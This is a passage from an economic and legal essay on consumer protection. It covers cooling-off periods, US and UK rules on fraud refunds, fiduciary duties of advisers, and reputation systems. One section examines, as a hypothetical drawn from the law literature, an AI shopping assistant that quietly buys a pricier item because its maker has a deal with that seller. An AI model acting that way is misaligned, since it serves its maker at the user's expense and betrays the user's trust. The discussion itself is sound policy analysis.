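Measured cancellation rates are far below 46%. In 2010 Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of these, 155, mostly home improvement contractors, gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Thirty-five per cent said customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. The businesses that agreed to talk may have been more scrupulous than the rest, which would have given their customers less reason to cancel.

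Older studies that Sovern reviews also suggest that consumers rarely use cooling-off periods. A 1981 survey for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something covered by the rule, and found nobody who had used it. In a companion survey, executives of direct-selling firms estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Perhaps few buyers had anything to regret. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern conceded that sellers may have responded to the rules by offering better deals. In the 1981 survey, 81% of the 53 executives who remembered their company's practices before the FTC's rule took effect said that it had already let customers cancel. But a witness at the FTC's 1971 hearings thought that dishonest firms would carry on as before, since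 they could tolerate an occasional cancellation.

Complaints from Michigan, which already had a cancellation law, suggest that dissatisfied buyers don't use the right much either. The state's consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year, and only seven of those customers had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Some of the other 61 may have complained about faults that appeared later. Even so, the share of complainants who asked to cancel is more relevant to protection than the overall cancellation rate, because satisfied customers have no loss to recover. In the formula for the yearly gain from coherence, r is the share of losses that buyers recover. If 10% of customers regret a purchase and 1% cancel, r is 10%, about the same as the proportion in Michigan.

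Many buyers never read the notice. Of the businesses in Sovern's study that gave only a written notice, 53% said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud. The businesses chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Haupt, in *An Economic Analysis of Consumer Protection in Contract Law*, adds that buyers who receive a lot of information feel secure in their decision and see no reason to read it again. But ignorance of the right can't be the whole explanation for why buyers don't cancel, because 80% of buyers in the 1981 consumer survey said they had known of it before they agreed to buy.

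Buyers also grow attached to what they own. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. Buyers may grow attached even before delivery, which sellers often delay until the cooling-off period ends. Another study found that people preferred a restaurant more strongly once they held a coupon for it. Buyers also tend to dismiss evidence that they chose badly once they have signed. Hoeppner, in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012), links an unintended effect of the rules to people's wishes to return a favour (reciprocation) and to stand by what they have said (consistency). If so, the wish to appear consistent helps keep people in purchases they no longer want.

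The right to cancel may even increase sales. Buyers tend to overestimate how likely they are to cancel, so they may agree to a doubtful purchase thinking they can back out, and then never do. In Sovern's survey, 31% of businesses thought that customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, while 58% thought not. During a lawsuit over a loan, the lender First Alliance defended itself in the press by pointing out that the borrower had had two chances to rescind.

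Australian research by Paul Harrison suggests that the buyer's inaction is the main obstacle. Harrison studied home sales of educational software in 2009. He recalls in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people who had signed a large finance contract for a poor product were very unlikely to cancel within ten days. In later work, he found that customers kept their first choice even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. In 1971, a New York consumer group proposed a similar opt-in rule to the FTC, under which no door-to-door sale would be complete until the buyer sent a notice of approval. Buyers who did nothing would keep their money, but some would lose purchases they wanted because they forgot to reply.

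The existing rules cost sellers little. Eighty-three per cent of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about costs said that the right had cost them nothing or very little, but this is to be expected of a right that hardly anyone uses. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that such rules have lasted because government advisers gradually found a new rationale for them, as remedies for psychological biases, and not because they are effective.

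### Which inconsistencies a few days can repair

A cooling-off period can help someone whose preference appears under pressure and fades within days, like the purifier buyer's, but not someone whose preferences form a stable cycle. The professor in the dean's office prefers each new contract to the old one just as much the next morning, and would let all three swaps stand. A right to withdraw could help the professor recover the $60 only if the professor considered the three swaps together while all of them could still be cancelled. Someone who did that would probably not have made all three swaps in the first place.

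Nor does a short delay correct a mistaken forecast. Two weeks after joining, a gym member may still be just as optimistic about how often they will go. The borrower who plans to repay early discovers the mistake when the first payment falls due. Someone who buys a cheap printer learns the price of ink when the first cartridge runs out, and a homeowner may not learn that the roof leaks until it rains. (If the seller lied about the roof, fraud law may help.)

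A longer period would cover more of these losses. EU buyers who withdraw from a service that has begun at their request pay in proportion to what they have received. A gym could likewise let members leave at any time and charge them only for the months they had used. The monthly members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study already had a contract much like that, but those who stopped going were slow to cancel.

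## Fraud law, refunds and reimbursement

A homeowner who learns after the cancellation deadline that the seller lied about the roof can still turn to fraud law. This law is meant to deter fraud through the threat of punishment, and it also determines who bears the loss when fraud succeeds.

The first job is difficult when the fraudster may live abroad and the victim never learns who it was. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, criminals succeeded in 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in 2025. (A case is one card or account, so one victim can count more than once.) The specialist police unit that the industry pays for has won 1,110 convictions since 2004. Other police forces prosecute fraud too, and one conviction may end a scheme that would have robbed thousands, but a fraudster's chance of being convicted is probably low. Banks'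 own defences stop much more fraud, and in 2025 they blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission.

### One loss of $1,000 under different rules

When a fraudulent payment goes through, how much of the loss the customer bears depends heavily on how the money left the account. Suppose a thief in the United States spends $1,000 on a stolen credit card. Under the Truth in Lending Act, the cardholder owes at most $50 of it.

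The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's liability for debit card theft according to how quickly they report it. The limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone, and $500 if they take longer. If a theft appears on a bank statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, they can lose whatever the thief takes after that. Carelessness before the theft doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card, so the law encourages quick reporting but does little to encourage customers to guard the card.

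Now suppose the customer used the credit card willingly, but the $1,000 sofa never arrived. US law treats a charge for undelivered goods as a billing error. The customer has 60 days from the statement to dispute it in writing, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The issuer can usually recover the money through a chargeback, a procedure under the card networks' rules that takes the payment back from the seller's bank, which then takes it from the seller. If the seller has disappeared, its bank bears the loss, so the bank has a reason to vet the sellers it signs up. Debit card buyers have no equivalent federal right, but the networks' rules often let their banks file a chargeback too.

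In the third case, a caller pretends to be from the bank's security team and persuades the customer to transfer $1,000 to a "safe" account. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers transfers that somebody else makes without the customer's authority, and the customer made this one. Unless the bank volunteers a refund or stops the money in time, the customer loses all of it. If the caller had talked the customer into reading out a passcode and used it to make the transfer, the law would count the transfer as unauthorised and the bank would owe a refund. Who bears the loss depends on who made the transfer, even though the lie and the customer's gullibility are the same in both versions.

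In Britain since October 2024, the customer who pressed the button has usually got the money back too.

| What happened to the 1,000 | Customer bears | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| US: thief uses credit card | Up to $50 | Card issuer, or the shop that accepted the card |
| US: thief uses debit card, customer reports promptly | Up to $50 | Bank, or the shop |
| US: credit card purchase never arrives | Nothing | Seller, or the seller's bank |
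| US: customer makes a transfer after a lie | $1,000 | Nobody |
| UK: customer makes a transfer after a lie | Up to £100 | Customer's bank £450, receiving bank £450 |

### Britain's reimbursement rules

The British call the third case authorised push payment fraud. Until 2024 a voluntary code covered most large banks, and a customer's chances of being repaid depended on the bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the share of losses repaid by the 14 largest banking groups differed by 61 percentage points between the best and the worst.

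The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the compulsory scheme in full. The victim's bank must repay the victim, normally within five business days, and can then collect half of the refund from the bank that received the money. Before the scheme, receiving banks generally paid nothing, although they supply the accounts that fraudsters use to collect the money.

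The regulator lets the customer's bank deduct an excess of up to £100, so that customers still have something to lose. If the bank waives the excess on a £1,000 claim, it pays £550 and the receiving bank pays £450, which is half of the amount left after the excess. Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. In *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the regulator estimated that this cap would still allow full repayment in 99.8% of cases, covering 90% of the money lost. Victims have 13 months from the last payment to claim.

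A bank can refuse to reimburse customers who are committing fraud themselves or who were grossly negligent, which the regulator takes to mean a significant degree of carelessness. Gross negligence applies only if the customer ignored a specific warning about the payment, delayed reporting the fraud, withheld information, or refused to involve the police. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it can't refuse a claim on that ground or deduct the excess if the customer's vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

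The scheme does not cover payments abroad or transfers to the customer's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, even if the customer then sends the cryptocurrency to a fraudster. It also excludes disputes with legitimate sellers. Someone who pays by bank transfer for a sofa that an honest shop never delivers has to rely on ordinary consumer law, while the American with the credit card can dispute the charge.

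### How much victims get back

Official repayment rates differ because they measure different things. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that firms reimburse 97% of claims within the scheme's scope. In figures updated on 30 July 2026, the regulator reports that victims received £316m in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The remainder includes the excess and sums above the cap. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts the repaid share of all confirmed losses from domestic transfer fraud at 65%, up from 54% before the scheme.

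The 65% figure is the most useful measure of the residual loss, because victims are left out of pocket whether their claim falls outside the scheme or their bank wrongly refuses it. Customers' chances of repayment also still depend on their bank. Frontier Economics found repayment rates from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain part of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used this exception.

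Victims of unauthorised payments do much better. Banks refund them fully in more than 98% of cases, according to UK Finance research cited by FF News. If the remaining cases are of average size, and banks block 70p of every £1 that fraudsters try to steal, customers lose less than 1p of that £1.

All these rates leave out people who never report the fraud, and a refund rule can't help people who don't ask for a refund. In a January 2025 survey cited by Frontier Economics, only half of transfer-fraud victims had sought reimbursement. Reporting to the authorities is rarer still in the United States, where FTC research has found that fewer than one in twenty victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Americans reported about $12.5 billion of fraud losses to the FTC in 2024. When the FTC adjusted its 2023 total for unreported fraud, it estimated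 losses of as much as $158 billion. For that figure, the agency assumed that people who lose large sums fail to report as often as people who lose small ones, which may be wrong.

### Whether refunds made customers careless

Before the scheme began, many payment firms predicted that customers would stop taking care once they knew they would be repaid, according to the regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). The firms thought the problem would be especially bad because customers would lose the refund only if they were grossly negligent.

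The regulator's main evidence that reimbursement has not made customers less careful is that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence because banks have to prove gross negligence, and they told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A moderate drop in caution would hardly show up in the rejection rate. Banks could prove that customers were pretending to be victims in only 0.5% of claims by value, though a few banks suspect there are more.

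A better reason to doubt the prediction is that only 24% of consumers in the January 2025 survey knew the scheme existed, and people can't become less careful because of a protection they have never heard of. But this also means the prediction has not been properly tested, and the result could change as more people learn about the scheme.

FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes another survey by the regulator, of more than 1,500 adults, which found that victims who had been repaid felt more vigilant afterwards. This is plausible, since being robbed is unpleasant even with a refund. But the finding is self-reported, and the worry that reimbursement makes customers less careful was mostly about those who had not yet been defrauded.

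### Whether fraud rose or fell

Frontier Economics estimates that domestic transfer fraud fell by 21%, or £73m a year, in the scheme's first year compared with 2023. It used data from firms that handle 95% of these payments and adjusted for a regular summer peak. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

Yet UK Finance reports that losses from authorised transfer fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4m. The two sources count by different dates. Frontier Economics assigns a fraud to the month when the victim paid, and UK Finance to the month when the bank closed the claim. Investment fraud makes this matter a great deal, because victims may believe for a year or more that their money is growing. A firm that represents such victims found an average delay of 18 months among its clients, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 must concern payments from before the scheme. (If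 that delay is typical, many victims of investment fraud will also miss the 13-month deadline.)

To make the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only frauds that victims reported within six months. This works for frauds that victims discover quickly, but leaves out many that they discover later. UK Finance (2026) objected on the day of publication that data by payment date give an incomplete picture, and this objection is reasonable for investment and romance fraud.

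The most recent figures are harder to explain by delay. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance data for the first half of 2026, in which losses from authorised transfers rose by 22% on a year earlier and cases by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, and most buyers presumably notice within weeks that the goods haven't arrived. This doesn't refute the estimate for the first year, because UK Finance also counts payments outside the scheme and purchase scams involve small sums. But Frontier Economics' data, which end in September 2025, already show the number of fraudulent payments rising again that spring and summer, mostly in low-value scams. I think the first-year fall was real, but it may not have lasted.

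It is hard to tell whether the scheme caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five that had been receiving the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had been receiving the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this difference would be expected anyway, because firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, relative to the payments they handled, and bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. One firm outside the old voluntary code said that its new liability had led the chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls, and that the rule was the main reason for the investment that followed.

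Some of the fraud may have moved. Losses on transfers abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in these frauds grew from roughly £59m to £153m, although that growth began before the scheme did.

### Who pays instead

The money for a refund does not usually come from the fraudster. Customers' banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, so the British scheme reverses a small part of the loss and shifts most of it.

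For every £100 stolen in 2023, banks repaid £54 and victims bore £46. After the scheme began, criminals stole £79 for every £100 they had taken in 2023. Banks repaid 65% of that, or about £51, and victims bore £28. Victims' losses therefore fell by about 40%, roughly half because criminals stole less and half because banks repaid a larger share. The banks' refund bill hardly changed, which agrees with Frontier Economics' industry-wide finding.

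Banks did spend more on preventing fraud and handling claims, by an estimated £44m to £56m a year. Subtracting this from the £73m fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m. If frauds that take longer to report fell in proportion, the benefit would rise by £18m. If the scheme caused all of the growth in fraud on transfers abroad, it would fall by £39m. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a loss of £4m to a gain of £8m. Frontier Economics still thinks the true balance is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

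Whoever pays for a loss has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a filter costing £400,000 a year would stop £1m of stolen money from reaching accounts at one bank. Before October 2024, the receiving bank would have saved nothing by buying it. Now that bank owes half of the refunds, so the filter would save it about £500,000 and be worth buying. A £600,000 filter still wouldn't be worth buying for the bank, even though it would prevent £1m of theft. Splitting refunds between the sending and receiving banks gives each a reason to prevent fraud, but a weaker one than if it paid the full amount.

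Social media and telephone companies have even less reason to prevent fraud, because only banks have to reimburse victims. In 2025, 66% of transfer-fraud cases began online and another 17% through telecoms. UK Finance wants those companies to share the cost. Its members would save money, but the argument for charging receiving banks applies here too, since a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before any payment reaches a bank. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

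Fraud losses can fall when the industry has to bear them, as it has for longer with cards. UK card fraud losses fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, and the average theft by remote purchase fell from £300 to £132. Chip cards have made counterfeits nearly useless in countries that read the chip. Other changes over the same years may also have contributed, but cardholders could not have built these defences themselves.

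Customers bear some of the cost of refunds and reimbursement. A shop that loses one order in 200 to chargebacks has to charge everyone else about 0.5% more to break even. Banks may recover their costs through fees or lower interest on savings, and customers whose payments look risky now face more delays and questions. For most people this amounts to cheap insurance. The burden is heavier for small payment firms, and at one of them refund costs rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of revenue.

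### Lies and inconsistent preferences

These protections mostly address deception, which can work even on a perfectly coherent agent. In an advance-fee fraud, for example, a caller asks for $200 to release a $10,000 inheritance. A victim who thinks there is a 5% chance that the inheritance exists values that chance at $500, so they pay. The caller then invents another $200 tax, then a courier's charge. The repeated payments resemble a money pump, but they don't require incoherent preferences. A perfectly coherent agent with the same beliefs would also pay, and would stop only when the broken promises had lowered its estimate of the chance below 2%. The victim needs to know that there is no inheritance, and more consistent preferences would not help them learn that.

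Many of the banks' defences supply information of this kind. One service shows customers, before they pay, whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. It helps against criminals who pose as a solicitor or a builder and send false account details. The share of transfer-fraud losses that came from payments diverted in this way fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The check does not help against a bogus investment firm that collects money under its own name, and losses to investment fraud reached a record £221.5m in 2025.

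The recruit in the dean's office paid the intended person for the intended purpose, so Britain's scheme would not cover the loss, and an American bank would owe no refund because the recruit authorised the payment. These rules recover none of the loss from a pure money pump. They substitute for vigilance and information much more than for coherence.

They may still help some people whose preferences change under pressure, because a bank that delays a suspicious payment gives its customer a short cooling-off period. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work went to a British bank branch to get another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. But banks look for payments that resemble fraud, so they would not delay three charges of $20 from the dean's office.

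## Fiduciary duties

Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers are fiduciaries, whose job includes judging whether a client's honest purchase is a good idea. A bank clerk doesn't have that job, but may delay a payment that looks like fraud. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) defines a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the principal who employs them. Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own, and care means working as competently and attentively as a prudent person in the same position would.

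An ordinary seller owes a buyer much less than a fiduciary would. A car dealer must not lie about the mileage, but may sell customers a bigger car than they need for as much as they will pay. The customer is equally free to bargain for the lowest price the dealer will accept.

A fiduciary relationship lets a client who knows less or wavers leave decisions to someone better informed or calmer. If the client later sues, a court asks whether the decisions served the client. A fiduciary who fails this test may have to compensate the client for the loss or hand over the profit. The fiduciary can sometimes be liable even if the client lost nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who breaches the duty of loyalty by trading shares on what a client has told them.

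The law review article *Consumer Agents* (2026) explains why helpers may need stricter rules than sellers. Shoppers at a car dealership know the business wants their money, but they are less wary of a broker who seems to be on their side. Before the mortgage crisis that began in 2007, many borrowers let mortgage brokers choose their loans, although the brokers earned more from loans with higher interest rates. More courts have since held mortgage brokers to a fiduciary duty or something close to it. Making brokers disclose their commissions is a weaker remedy, because some customers don't know the law requires the disclosure and take it as a sign of honesty.

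### A client who changes their mind with the market

Suppose a client has $100,000 in a share fund. Shares fall by 20%, and the frightened client asks for safety. Shares then rise by 25%, back to where they started, and the client asks for high returns again. A salesperson who earns a 3% commission on each switch carries out both requests. The table compares this client with one who keeps 60% in shares and 40% in cash throughout.

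| | Client who switches | Client with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After shares fall 20% | $80,000 | $88,000 |
| After moving to cash | $77,600 | No move |
| After shares rise 25% | $77,600 | $100,000 |
| After moving back to shares | $75,272 | No move |

The salesperson has earned $4,728 and the client has lost $24,728, though nobody lied. Most of the loss comes from selling low and buying back high, which was bad luck as well as bad judgment, since the first switch would have saved money if shares had kept falling. The commissions are the true money pump, because they take about 6% of the client's money in every cycle even if share prices never move.

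Loyalty forbids an adviser to recommend a switch for the sake of the commission. Care requires the adviser to find out what the money is for, when the client will need it, and how large a fall the client can bear. For someone who won't touch the money for 15 years, the adviser might suggest the fixed plan in the table, which turns a 20% fall into a 12% one that the client may be able to sit through. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns about $1,000 whether or not the client switches. (Even this fee creates a conflict, because the adviser earns less if the client uses the savings to pay off a mortgage.)

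In this example, the duty of care matters more than the duty of loyalty. An adviser who took no commission but followed every request would save the client $4,728 of the loss and would not prevent the other $20,000.

### Which wish is the client's interest

The adviser still has to decide whether to act on what the client wants when frightened or what they want when hopeful. Following the latest instruction respects the client's right to use their money as they like, but it leads to both switches in the table. Following the calmer wish would work for the buyer of the air purifier, whose enthusiasm faded overnight, but it works less well for an investor, who may feel calm in a rising market and still be overconfident.

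A better test is whether anything has changed apart from prices. A client who has lost their job has a new reason to want safety, and the adviser should act on it. If only prices have changed, the client's conflicting wishes are both evidence about how much risk they can live with. Someone who panics at a 20% fall may own too many shares. The adviser could respond to that fear by cutting shares to 40% of the portfolio and keeping them there, even after a rally.

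Courts struggle to protect inconsistent clients because these clients have usually asked for whatever the adviser did. The salesperson in the example can show that the client requested each switch. A careful adviser writes down the client's aims at the start, so that a court can compare later advice with them.

Legislation can leave open which of a person's conflicting wishes to follow. In the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, US senator Mark Warner (2026) drafted duties for software that acts on a consumer's behalf. The software must not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, and it must not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. If a user orders it to sell everything after a crash, it might be unable to obey both rules, and the draft doesn't let users waive either. Benthall and Shekman at least take up the question early, since their procedure has designers identify the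 principals and assess their best interests before turning to loyalty and care.

### Evidence from financial advisers

Commissions strongly influence what brokers sell. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, which are retirement products whose value depends on investments. Insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from zero to over 10% of the customer's investment, and commissions were higher on annuities with higher expenses and more complaints. Sales were about four times as sensitive to the brokers' interests as to the investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, and sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%.

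Outright misconduct is also common. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. About a third of the offenders were repeat offenders. In the 2016 version of the study, past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

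About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but other financial services employers partly undid this punishment by hiring 44% of them within a year. Roughly 72 of every 100 offenders were therefore working in the industry a year later. Misconduct was concentrated at firms with retail customers and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and make their money from unsophisticated clients, while others use a clean record to attract more sophisticated ones. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) still finds that about one adviser in fifteen has a history of serious misconduct.

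These records come from customer disputes and disciplinary cases, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. The client in the table would probably never complain about switches they had asked for. The overall rates also don't show whether fiduciary duties help, because they include both advisers who owe these duties and advisers who don't.

The best evidence on that question comes from differences between states. Some states' courts impose a fiduciary duty on financial advisers whom other states treat as ordinary salespeople. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some time after purchase. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. For example, $100,000 that grows at 4.25% a year instead of 4% is worth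 about $10,800 more after twenty years.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, which could help or hurt clients. If the duty makes bad advice more expensive to give, through lawsuits for example, it will tend to keep out the firms that would have given it. If it raises the cost of doing business in general, through paperwork and insurance, it will keep out good firms too. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice. But sales data leave out people who found no adviser and bought nothing, so the gain for buyers may overstate the gain for everyone.

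### The American rule on retirement advice

The United States has tried for more than a decade to settle when retirement advice makes someone a fiduciary. The most disputed case is the rollover, when a worker moves savings out of an employer's retirement plan. A rollover may be the largest financial decision the worker ever makes, and the adviser may deal with the worker only once.

A 2024 rule would have extended fiduciary duties to many brokers and insurance agents who recommend rollovers. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July and later struck it down. The Department of Labor (2026) removed it from the federal regulations on 18 March 2026 and has no plans to write another. The department has gone back to a five-part test from 1975, under which an adviser is a fiduciary only if, among other things, they give advice regularly. Someone who recommends a single rollover can therefore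 avoid the duty.

The department argued that the rule had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the customer. Customers may trust a salesperson whether or not the law recognises the relationship, though the distinction is reasonable in principle. Brokers also keep the forms of pay that create the conflict. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) lists revenue sharing and sales charges among the arrangements that can continue under the older test. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) reports that the federal Regulation Best Interest and similar state standards are unaffected, so customers still have some protection.

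### Duties of loyalty for AI assistants

An AI shopping assistant can have the same conflict of interest as a broker. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the assistant's maker has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

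Something similar may already have happened with simpler software. *Consumer Agents* describes a lawsuit alleging that the shopping tool Honey promised to look for coupons but applied worse ones that earned it a kickback. The article proposes that the law first stop large platforms from shutting out such tools, then hold some of the tools to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an assistant, since software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests, use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user consents to more, and get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only while the assistant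 was acting for the user, and would start in fields such as finance and health care. Courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own, because agency law presupposes that the principal directly controls the agent. Warner's proposal, which he introduced on 21 July 2026, would create comparable duties by statute. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

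Enforcement would be difficult. The user in the example doesn't know they have lost $25, and would be unlikely to sue over that amount if they did. *Consumer Agents* suggests relying partly on rival businesses. The seller who offered the item at $425 has lost a whole sale, so has more reason to complain to a court or regulator, but would first have to find out. The article also considers inspections like those for restaurants and banks.

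A further objection is that too many parties control an AI assistant. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, toolmakers and users all shape its behaviour, whereas the law treats human agency as a series of relationships between one principal and one agent. This makes it harder to find out who caused a disloyal choice, but it is a weaker argument against making one company responsible for the result, as British banks are for frauds that other people commit.

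Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is also concerned that assistants may serve their maker instead of the user, and has so far relied on existing law. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* pairs its research with guidance for businesses. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* summarises the guidance's main points as openness about the use of AI, compliance with consumer law, human oversight and quick correction of problems. A company could do all of this and still build an assistant that prefers the $450 offer, unless a court or regulator found that preference misleading or unfair.

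### Moving the demand for coherence to the protector

A fiduciary duty shifts the need to be coherent from the client to the adviser. The client may ask for safety in March and high returns in September without breaking any rule, but an adviser who recommends cash in March and shares in September has to explain how both served the same aims. With such an adviser, the client gains little by becoming more consistent. In the example, they could save at most the fee of about $1,000 a year, and only by dismissing the adviser.

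A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to pursue the client's aims consistently, which is harder to check from outside than whether the adviser is coherent. Coherence alone is not enough, because a salesperson on commission is also coherent, since every switch they recommend serves the single aim of earning more.

Advisers may also fail to provide the steadiness that clients lack. *Consumer Agents* cites a field experiment in which investment advisers generally did not steer investors away from riskier strategies with higher fees, and may have reinforced the investors' biases. A fiduciary duty gives advisers a reason to do better, but an adviser who shares the client's panic will give bad advice even when acting loyally.

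AI assistants might be steadier in some respects. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters and their assistants. Each contract included an extra charge that renters could avoid by cancelling online before a deadline. Renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. That figure rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them, and to 93% with one that only gave advice and reminders. The renters failed to act on what they had read, much like the gym members who stopped going but took months to cancel. Real customers almost never read such terms, so an assistant would have to tell them about the charge as well as help them avoid it.

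## Reputation systems

An adviser who recommends a single rollover may never deal with the client again, so the client can't punish bad advice by taking later business elsewhere. The adviser has more to lose if the client can warn future customers. A reputation system collects these warnings and shows them to strangers, who can then avoid a bad seller without going to court.

### When honesty pays

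Suppose a seller can gain an extra g by cheating one buyer, for example by sending a cheap copy, but everyone then finds out and nobody buys from the seller again. A seller who stays honest earns a profit of v on each later sale. Later profits count for less, partly because the seller may have left the business by then, so let the profit from each sale count for a fraction D of the profit from the one before. The future profits are then worth Dv + D²v + D³v + … = Dv/(1 − D), and staying honest is at least as profitable as cheating when this is at least g.

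If there is a 5% chance after each sale that the seller will stop trading, and no other reason to discount, D is 0.95 and the seller can expect D/(1 − D) = 19 more sales. At $5 profit each, the seller's good name is worth $95, so it isn't worth losing for a gain of $40. A seller who expected fewer than eight more sales would take the $40.

This assumes that cheating always costs the seller every later sale. The table shows how much less a cheat loses if something goes wrong.

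| Change to the example | What the seller loses by cheating |
|---|---|
| No change | $95 |
| Only half of cheated buyers post a rating | $47.50 on average |
| Seller can start again under a new name | About $24 |
| Seller can buy a convincing record for $10 | $10 |
| Buyers never notice the harm | Nothing |
| Seller is making a last sale | Nothing |

The figure for a new name assumes that newcomers earn only $3 a sale, instead of $5, on their first 20 sales. To deter a $40 cheat, buyers would have to hold newcomers' profits to about $1.70 a sale. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, explain that buyers must put sellers with no record at some disadvantage because sellers with a bad record can easily start over. Honest newcomers therefore earn less because of the dishonest ones.

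A last sale can do more damage than the table shows. Buyers who knew which sale was the last would expect the seller to cheat, and would stay away. The seller would then have nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. Reputation works better if nobody knows when a seller will stop.

Ratings also fail for credence goods, services whose necessity and quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A polite mechanic who replaces a part that didn't need replacing may well get five stars. The professor in the dean's office might also give the dean a good rating, because the professor preferred each new contract to the one before.

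### What a good name was worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay normally paid before receiving the goods. Resnick and colleagues tested how much more they would pay a seller with a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards under a name with a score above 2,000 (positive ratings minus negative ones). For the experiment, he also sold under seven new names with no ratings. He paired similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under the established name. Both lots had the same starting price and came with the same service.

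Swanson sold 63% of the 198 lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% less to about 19% more. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who didn't need the ratings. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 17% of the bidders on the established name's lots, but only 11% on the others.

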